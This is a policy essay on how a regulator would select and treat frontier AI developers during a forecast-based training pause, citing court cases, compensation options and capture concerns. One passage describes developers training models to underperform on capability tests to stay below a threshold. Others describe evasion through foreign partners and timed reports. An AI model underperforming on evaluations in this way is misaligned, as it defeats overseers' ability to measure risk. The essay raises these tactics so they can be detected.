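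The regulator could also cap the combined risk, say at a 20 percent chance that any company outside the pause crosses the danger threshold. If five companies were equally likely to cross, the regulator would have to pause three of them and would have no good reason for choosing those three. Advance checks on large training runs at all five would be easier to defend.

In practice, the chances of crossing the threshold won't be independent, because the companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Suppose there are five companies like Firm C and a 20 percent chance that a new method doubles everyone's pace. Each company then has about an 11 percent chance of crossing within six months. If those chances were independent, there would be a 43 percent chance that at least one company crosses and about a 1 percent chance that three or more do. Because all five depend on the same new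 method, the chances are instead 23 percent and 10 percent.

Correlated progress therefore makes failures rarer but much worse. A regulator could prepare by keeping a second list of companies that would pass the cutoff if progress were twice as fast as it is now. The regulator would also state in advance what evidence would activate the list, such as training losses falling faster than planned at two companies in the same month.

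### What a court meant by "probable"

US courts have had to judge forecasts about what a company would do. In 2021 Meta agreed to buy Within, the maker of the virtual-reality workout app Supernatural. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the purchase, arguing that Meta would otherwise have entered the market with its own fitness app, so the deal would remove a future competitor.

In *FTC v. Meta* (2023), Judge Edward Davila refused to grant an injunction. The FTC had to show a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered, which Davila read as noticeably more than 50 percent. Meta had ample money and engineers, but it would have needed outside help with the workouts and a studio to film them. Its staff had discussed turning the game *Beat Saber* into a fitness product, but Davila found the evidence inconclusive. The FTC did not appeal, and the companies closed the deal.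 Cernak (2023), an antitrust lawyer, points out that the court still accepted much of the FTC's legal argument about future competitors.

A standard a little above 50 percent implies that a needless ban is somewhat worse than a missed entry. That may be reasonable for fitness apps. For AI, it would probably cover Firm B over six months (63 percent) but not over four (33 percent), and it would leave out Firm C even at double the pace. Judges set this standard themselves when applying the merger statute, which covers deals whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially but doesn't specify how likely a future competitor's entry must be. If Congress wants an AI regulator to act on a 25 percent chance, it should write that number into the law.

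When the harm is grave, a legal standard can sometimes be met by a chance below 50 percent. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the Supreme Court reasoned that someone with a 10 percent chance of persecution could have a "well-founded fear" of it, which is the standard for asylum. A related protection against deportation requires persecution to be more likely than not.

Even with a low cutoff, the regulator could have to prove the underlying facts, such as the size of Birch's run and the test scores of its latest checkpoint, to the usual civil standard of more likely than not. It would then have to show that, given those facts, Birch's chance of crossing the danger threshold is above 25 percent. The regulator would have much better evidence of Birch's intentions than the FTC had of Meta's, since Birch has reserved the chips and is halfway through the run, so the main doubt would be about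 what the run will produce.

### A number, a panel or a simple rule

A company also needs to know whether a rule applies to it. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that an uncertain definition imposes unnecessary costs, partly because cautious companies may do more than the law requires. A cutoff based on probability makes this harder, because Firm B can't look up its own chance of crossing the danger threshold.

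Fixed limits on computing power, like those in EU and California law, are much clearer. New York has the same limit as California (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training it, and others can check the amount afterward. But fixed limits go out of date. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ within a year to keep covering the same capability.

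For deciding who is close to the threshold, the regulator has three main options:

| Rule | Accuracy | Speed | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind any company with more than a 25 percent chance of crossing | Best, if the data are good | Days, once the data are in | Moderate, because companies can dispute every input |
| Let a panel of experts decide | Can allow for a failed run or a new method, but forecasters have a poor record on AI | Probably weeks | Weakest, because so much rests on opinion |
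| Bind any company within six months of the leader | Crude, and slow to notice a change of pace | The same day | Strongest, though companies can still manipulate their scores |

The simple rule works better if the regulator counts the six months from the threshold instead of from the leader. Suppose Alder's model is 5 points past the threshold, which is about four months of progress. A company seven months behind Alder would be less than three months from the threshold, but a rule that counts from the leader would not cover it.

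With that change, the simple rule and the formula would bind nearly the same companies for a 90-day pause. At 14 points a year, a company six months from the threshold has a 22 percent chance of crossing it within four months, and the chance reaches the 25 percent cutoff at 5.7 months. Companies can also understand the simple rule without statistical expertise.

Measuring the six months is harder, because the uncertainty in a single ECI score can amount to about three months in either direction. Counting from the threshold doesn't remove this problem, because the follower's own score is uncertain too.

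The numerical cutoff is also easier to dispute than it looks. The regulator's four-month forecast puts Firm B slightly below the threshold, so Firm B would cross only if the forecast were too low. If Firm B persuaded the regulator that the forecast was more accurate, with a typical error of less than about 2 points instead of 3, its chance of crossing would drop below 25 percent and the pause would not apply to it.

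In the long-term system Lifland and colleagues prefer, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which must not exceed a maximum such as a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe. They concede that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. They also propose a simpler rule that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. This cutoff moves forward automatically, and an inspector can check compliance using the date a model finished training.

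Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar choice in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when deciding which work a pacing rule should restrict. They want a definition that holds up when companies relabel their work and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They would also rather include harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI. They note that counting everything a company does would meet all these tests but leave no room for safety research. Similarly, the simplest list would include every AI developer, but would stop companies like Cedar needlessly. A compute cap like Larsen and Dean's would also need a rule for which companies to include if it applied only to frontier companies.

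The regulator should probably publish the six-month cutoff in advance and use it to draw up the first list. It could then add or remove companies as its forecasts improve, giving written reasons each time. An expert panel would be most useful for unusual cases, such as a company whose research team has just left.

Someone also has to update the line, because if the pace of progress doubles, the same 25 percent cutoff covers companies up to 11.4 points below the threshold instead of 6.7. Legislators may hesitate to let an agency do this, because the agency could extend its own powers or lack the expertise to revise the rule well. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, suggests periodic reviews, fixed procedures for updates and consistent timelines. For a pause, the law could fix the 25 percent cutoff and let the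 regulator update only the pace and the forecast error, using a published method.

### Ninety days from the first list

On 1 March, the regulator applies the cutoff to its latest files. Birch is 60 days from the threshold, and the pause lasts 90 days. Assuming smooth progress and the usual 3-point error, Birch has a 65 percent chance of crossing the threshold before 30 May, so the regulator adds it to the list under a provisional order. Cedar's chance is far below 1 percent, so it stays off the list.

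By then Birch may already have rushed. If it guessed in January that Alder was close, it could have put more chips on its own run. If tripling the chips on 1 February had tripled the speed, the run would have finished on 27 February, two days before the trigger. The warning sign is a company moving computing power from customers to training, which customers might notice as slower service or tighter usage limits. The regulator should watch for this at every leading company once any of them gets near the threshold. It should also test any model finished unexpectedly early, because an order to pause Birch's run would come too late if the run had already finished.

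Birch has until 15 March to answer. It can correct the regulator's figures, hand over newer test results or offer to limit the run. The regulator confirms or drops the three-week provisional order by 22 March, when it runs out. A company that expects to lose might use these weeks to move the work to a partner or a foreign subsidiary. There is plenty of hardware for this, since Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Kumar and Manning note that neither EU nor US rules would apply to a model trained and offered only in other jurisdictions.

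The signs would include a partner suddenly renting a large cluster, large transfers of data or weights, and Birch's researchers staying busy while its own chips serve customers. The order should therefore apply to the run, whichever company carries it out. It should bar Birch from supplying code, weights or staff to anyone else's version of the run, or acquiring the result. A US regulator could enforce that against Birch and its subsidiaries, but not against an independent foreign company that already had what it needed for the run.

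Larsen and Dean consider outside computing power one of the most worrying ways around their scheme, and would have companies state explicitly that they aren't using it that way. They expect companies to do a lot of internal checking before making such statements, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying. That seems plausible, at least where a false statement carries real liability.

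The regulator makes its first monthly reforecast on 31 March. If Birch restarted that day, it would be 60 days from the threshold with 60 days of the pause left, so it would have a 50 percent chance of crossing before the pause ends. If it restarted on 30 April, the chance would be 35 percent. These figures assume that Birch's research stands still until it restarts, which is too optimistic. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that a wait before using each new model for research has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use. Birch's researchers would do the same, so the regulator should add some progress to each new forecast.

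The reforecasts also give uncovered companies a reason to keep their models just under the line. A ceiling is meant to make companies stop there, so a low score isn't suspicious in itself. It becomes a problem if the company has trained the model to do badly on the test, or has put off a last round of reinforcement learning until the pause ends. Warning signs would include several companies' scores bunched a point or so below the line, or a run that ended early for no technical reason. Lifland and colleagues recommend including private benchmarks in any capability measure, which makes it harder to train a model for the test.

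Whether to add a developer to the list depends on whether the pause is likely to continue. Suppose Cedar rents a much larger cluster and doubles its pace, but on 20 March its best model is still 14 points below the threshold. Its chance of crossing by 30 May is well under 1 percent. If the regulator extends the pause by another 90 days, to 28 August, Cedar's chance over the whole period is 29 percent, and it belongs on the list. A regulator that expects to extend the pause should use the longer horizon at once. The likely mistake is noticing Cedar only when it releases a better model. If Cedar ordered many chips or hired many of Alder's staff, that would be an earlier sign.

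Officials find it harder to remove companies from the list than to add them. They will be blamed if a company they release crosses the threshold, but nobody can prove that they held one needlessly. The list may therefore never shrink. Signs of this are that the written reasons stay the same from month to month, and that the regulator keeps resetting the horizon to 120 days even as the time left in the pause gets shorter.

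To prevent this, each listing could lapse at the monthly review unless the regulator renews it on fresh evidence. A company might come off the list at once if its chance fell below 15 percent, or after two reviews in a row below 25 percent. This would keep small changes in the forecast from moving it on and off the list every month. Birch would probably stay on the list nearly to the end, because its chance would fall below 25 percent only in the last week. A bad result from its checkpoint could take it off the list much sooner.

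The order expires on 30 May unless the regulator extends it. The regulator should announce its decision by about 15 May, so that companies can plan and a court has time to hear objections. It might extend the pause only because that is easier than ending it. Reusing March's forecast to justify a renewal would suggest this. If the pause ends, every listed company may start its largest training run on the same morning. The regulator could see this coming about two weeks ahead from chip reservations that begin on 31 May, which would leave enough time to schedule tests of the first new checkpoints.

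## Fairness to developers stopped on a projection

If the pause ends on 30 May, Birch will have lost 90 days because of a forecast that gave it a 65 percent chance of crossing the threshold and a 35 percent chance of staying below it. Birch can object on several grounds, some much harder to answer than others.

### Stopped without breaking a rule

Birch's run was legal when it began, and none of Birch's models could break into the hospital network, so stopping it may seem unfair. The usual reply is that the regulator is preventing harm, not punishing anyone. A health authority can likewise quarantine a traveler who may be carrying a disease without implying that the traveler did anything wrong. Alder hasn't broken a rule either, since it reported its test result as the law required. The regulator stops both companies to prevent harm, based on a test result for Alder and a forecast for Birch.

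That reply is sound, but it limits what the regulator may do. If the order isn't a punishment, it should come without a fine or a finding of misconduct, and it should end when the danger ends. The quarantined traveler also gives up two weeks to protect other people, which is a good reason for them to pay for the hotel.

Some of the companies that might have to stop already accept common limits in principle. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sees "no path forward without regulation". It also reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. But the OpenAI and Microsoft leaders do not say they would stop well short of a limit because an official expects their next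 model to exceed it, which is harder to accept than the limit itself.

### A mistake nobody can prove

Birch may believe that the forecast was wrong, but it can't show this because the order stopped the run that would have tested the forecast. If a regulator stops 20 companies over several years, each with a 65 percent chance of crossing the threshold, it should expect to have stopped about seven of them needlessly, and nobody will ever know which seven. If all 20 were at the 25 percent cutoff, the number would be 15.

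The regulator's sealed forecasts can show that it forecasts badly, but they may never show whether it was right about Birch. The regulator should therefore have to justify its forecast when it stops the run, because Birch won't be able to refute it later. Any payment to Birch should depend only on the regulator having stopped the run, because Birch would never be paid if it first had to prove that its model would have been harmless.

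### The leader keeps its customers

During the pause, Alder can keep selling its older models, which may still be the best on the market. Birch was counting on its April model to win some of Alder's customers, but by June those customers may have signed long contracts with Alder.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the lull in AI releases last August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when the drivers line up behind a safety car and may not overtake. The field bunches up behind a real safety car, so the leader keeps its place but loses its margin, much as Alder would under a ceiling. Formula One also has a "virtual" safety car, which makes everyone slow down but keeps the gaps roughly as they were. This is closer to a freeze, and Birch should object to this version rather than the first.

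Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing and argues that each has its own politics. Input limits reduce the resources, mainly computing power, that go into improving AI. Safety gates make developers meet a standard before they go further, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. The three would probably affect competition differently:

| Kind of pacing | Who would probably gain | Who would probably lose |
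|---|---|---|
| Input limits | Companies with many customers for the models they already have | Companies that need a better model to attract customers |
| Safety gates | Companies with large safety teams, and any company already through the gate | Companies that must pay for the same proof out of smaller revenue |
| Speed limits | The leader, if everyone may advance by the same amount | Followers that were improving faster than the leader |

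Meta shows how a follower might come to like an input limit. Leicht writes that Mark Zuckerberg got people excited about the idea by suggesting that Meta might move more computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht adds that cynics might note Meta is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company with billions of users and no model in the top ten gives up much less by agreeing to do less research than Birch does, which is 60 days behind the front.

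The pause hurts Alder too, because its best model is finished but earns nothing, while Birch can still sell everything it sold in February. Lifland and colleagues designed their proposals so that companies could keep earning money from existing models. Leicht thinks pacing might suit people who want AI to advance quickly, because without it a frightened government could take much blunter action, such as shutting down "a lab or two". Birch would be a likely candidate for such a shutdown. Birch still loses the customers it would have won in May, however, so the complaint is partly justified.

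### A convenient crossing

Suppose Alder hears in February that Birch's run is going well. If Alder reports that its own model has crossed the threshold, the regulator will stop Birch for 90 days. Under a freeze, Alder would keep its whole lead.

Commentators have raised similar suspicions about Anthropic since September. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the wish to slow down may be sincere but argues that the leading companies would also find the extra time strategically useful. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row, and writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned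 about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the sale.

Investors didn't seem to mind Amodei's November announcements. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that Monday. The rise is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since the shares had dipped below their offering price the week before and investors may have welcomed a more careful company. Amodei concedes a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. The company's example has more influence when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

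A regulator doesn't have to decide whether Alder is sincere. A leading developer that wants a pause for safety and one that wants it for profit would submit the same test result, so the rules have to work for both. False reports are fairly easy to deal with, because the regulator repeats the test before it acts. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June framework, which would also help. Under it, evaluators could have no financial ties to the company, and a rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient one. The same system would work here, where the worry is that a company will pick an evaluator inclined to find that the threshold has been crossed.

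It is harder to prevent a developer from timing a true report to its own advantage. Alder could withhold a result for three weeks, or give its model extra training on hacking tasks so that it crosses the threshold just before Birch finishes. The regulator could make this harder by setting the test dates itself. A ceiling would also remove most of the reward for such timing.

### The charge of regulatory capture

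Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates, often by imposing rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, an investor and co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made this charge against Anthropic for months, though his argument has shifted.

In July, discussing open-weight models, Sacks said that treating Chinese models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, two US startups that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told the leading companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in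 return. He preferred product liability to a government approval system. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears about AI "a panic".

In October, Sacks criticized a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". In November, he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture outright. According to VandeHei and Allen, his reasons were that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

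Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion, and half the revenue of a startup earning $10 million. That is a good reason to exempt small companies from audits and reports. It is a weak argument against an order to Birch, because a startup that adapts a small model for an insurance company is nowhere near a threshold based on breaking into hospitals. A short list of companies within six months of the threshold is also close to what Sacks called reasonable in October.

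In reply to Sacks, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. That worry is reasonable, but it partly supports Sacks, since a regulator that takes it seriously has to watch many more companies. Startups that build on open weights make this harder because they begin with most of the capability, so the size of their own training runs is a poor indicator of how close they are to the threshold.

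Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry about forecasts, because the regulator would stop them on weaker evidence than it would need for a closed developer. Most of them are too far behind to be on the list. But if one did come close, a crossing would do more harm than Birch's, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and the cutoff formula sets a lower cutoff when the harm is greater. The regulator could soften this by letting a well-secured developer finish its model and blocking only the publication of the weights, although someone could still steal the model.

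Sacks prefers liability, which would let Birch train freely and pay for any damage afterward. But if a model stolen from Birch caused the $120 billion disaster in the earlier example and Birch had assets of $30 billion, it could pay for at most a quarter of the harm. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore make it only about a quarter as careful as it should be. Birch would also argue in court that the thief was to blame. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

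It would also not be enough for the leading companies to slow down by themselves, as Sacks proposed in September. Like the narrow order on Alder, this would leave Birch free to continue, and there would be no regulator to extend the slowdown when Birch catches up. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's answer that a law is the only way to "ensure universal compliance."

Capture can also produce weak rules. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies in the newsletter that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly found that a framework OpenAI published in June specified preemption, meaning the overriding of state laws, far more fully than the thresholds, the measurements or the institutions that would assess companies. Birch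 would need those less developed parts to contest a forecast. If companies write the first draft of a law, legislators should expect to write these parts themselves.

A government could also use forecasts to punish a company it dislikes. Lifland and colleagues point out that a limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company, while a rule based on someone's judgment of risk can single one out, and nobody may be able to prove the bias. Parekh describes Amodei's plan as close to a "license to train" because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. Extending a pause based on forecasts depends on the same kind of judgment, which is the best reason to publish the six-month cutoff in advance and apply it to every company on the same day.

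### What builders can and can't claim

Local governments have stopped planned projects for decades, and US courts have worked out when that is fair. In the early 1980s, runoff from new buildings was feeding algae that clouded Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border. From August 1981 to April 1984, a regional agency banned nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a development plan. The landowners had done nothing wrong, and no single house would have spoiled the lake.

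The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a rule permanently barring all economic use of land generally counts as a taking, even if the owner keeps the land. The Tahoe owners argued that the agency had taken all use of their land for 32 months and owed them compensation for that period.

The landowners lost six to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a temporary ban can't make land worthless, because the value comes back when the ban ends. He concluded that courts should instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. The owners had chosen not to argue their case on those grounds, so the Court decided only that such a ban isn't automatically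 a taking. It suggested that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

Stevens also argued that if agencies had to pay for every delay, they would rush their plans or stop using moratoriums, and owners would hurry to build before the new rules arrived. An AI regulator would face the same problem with developers who speed up their training runs. Stevens added that a temporary ban on a whole area is less likely to single out a few owners for a burden that the public should share.

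Birch's position differs from the landowners' in three ways, and they don't all point in the same direction:

- **Time matters more to Birch.** A trial court found that people around Lake Tahoe waited 25 years on average between buying a lot and building on it, so the ban cost them about a tenth of that period. Birch's model might have only a few months before a better one replaces it. A pause that also stops its main rivals reduces this loss, but Cedar and foreign developers can keep going.
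- **Birch can still use its property.** The Tahoe owners could hardly do anything with an empty lot. Birch can use its chips to serve customers, so it would have trouble claiming that the order had left them without value.
- **The regulator stops very few companies.** The Tahoe ban covered hundreds of owners under one rule, while Birch may be the only follower on the list. A judge might well see this as singling out.

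A court would probably not require compensation for a 90-day order under a published rule, but it might require it for an order that bound only Birch and that the regulator renewed for a year.

A builder who has already started sometimes has a better claim. Under the *vested rights* doctrine, a builder can finish a project under the old rules after the law changes. Most states require a valid permit and substantial work or spending in good faith. Washington State generally protects a builder who has filed a complete permit application. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a case from California, where the rule is strict, a developer had spent more than $2 million on grading, drains and other improvements when a new coastal law took effect. It lost because it had no building permit.

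Birch has spent far more than that, but it doesn't have a permit either. It could fairly answer that no agency was issuing permits for training runs. If the regulator had cleared the run in December, Birch would have a much stronger argument, so every clearance should state that a later trigger can suspend it. The government can usually stop even a builder with vested rights to prevent a serious danger to public health or safety, which is the purpose of the order. Birch also loses less than a builder with a half-finished house, because it can resume from a checkpoint.

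California later allowed property developers and local governments to sign agreements that fix the rules for a project in advance. A similar agreement could work for AI. Birch might accept a limit on reinforcement learning and a test every ten days, and in return the regulator would promise not to stop the run as long as the results stayed below an agreed score.

### What each remedy costs in safety

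Some remedies would help Birch at almost no risk to anyone else. Others would weaken the pause.

| Remedy | What Birch gains | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing soon after a provisional stop | A chance to correct the forecast within weeks | Almost none, because the run stays stopped |
| Quick court review | A check by someone outside the agency | A hurried judge may release a dangerous run |
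| Lighter duties than Alder's | Its business and small experiments continue | Better methods build up for use after the pause |
| Automatic expiry | The regulator must find fresh evidence to renew | A regulator that misses a deadline frees the run by accident |
| Paid use of idle chips | Income to replace part of its loss | None if the work is safety research, which may reduce the risk |
| Limits on what Alder may sell | Fewer customers lost to Alder | Alder has less reason to report a crossing |

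Giving a developer notice before the stop would be much more dangerous than giving it a hearing afterward. On 1 March, Birch's run has 50 days left. If the regulator gave two weeks' warning and Birch tripled its speed by tripling its chips, Birch would finish 42 of those 50 days of work before the order took effect.

Payment is the most useful remedy in the table, and the amounts are manageable. Suppose the run occupied 50,000 chips that would rent for $2 an hour each. Renting them for 90 days would cost the government $216 million, or 72 percent of the $300 million loss assumed for Birch in the earlier example. A cash payment alone would only move the loss from Birch to taxpayers, but renting the chips would give the public something in return if researchers used them to study how to make models like Alder's safe. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish most of the code and results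 from such research, so that any company secretly working on capabilities would help its competitors.

The government shouldn't pay for lost profits, which are easy to exaggerate. It should also pay only for runs that the developer disclosed well before the trigger. Otherwise a struggling developer could plan an enormous run in the hope of being paid to stop. If the money comes out of the regulator's own budget, officials might hesitate to stop a run that they ought to stop.

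An industry fund would avoid this. Five frontier companies could cover a $300 million loss by paying in $60 million each. They would have to agree to the fund before a trigger, when it should look fair to all of them because none knows whether it will be in Alder's position or Birch's.

Limits on Alder need more care, because if Alder had to stop selling its older models, it would lose so much by reporting a crossing that it might avoid running the test. But the regulator should keep Alder from profiting indirectly from the dangerous model. For instance, Alder could use that model to write training data for its older products and sell the improved versions while Birch is paused. Banning this would take away little that Alder had before the pause. A ban on new exclusive contracts longer than a few months would also protect Birch's chance to compete in June.

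### The two mistakes compared

In the earlier example, a needless stop costs $300 million, and failing to stop a company that crosses the threshold costs $900 million more than stopping it would have. Birch has a 65 percent chance of crossing, so stopping it costs an average of $105 million in needless losses, while leaving it alone costs an average of $585 million. For a company with a 5 percent chance, stopping it costs an average of $285 million and leaving it alone costs $45 million. The regulator should uphold that company's complaint and leave it off the list.

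The two losses also fall on different people. If the regulator stops Birch by mistake, Birch's owners and staff bear a loss of known size, and the regulator knows whom to pay. After $216 million in rent, Birch would be $84 million short. It might also lose its chance to lead, which is harder to price.

If the regulator wrongly lets Birch continue, everyone exposed to a second dangerous model bears the risk, and most of them will never have heard of Birch. No fund could compensate them for a large disaster. Alder loses too, because it could come out of the pause behind Birch even though it reported its result and stopped when told. Seeing this, the next company in Alder's position might choose not to run the test.
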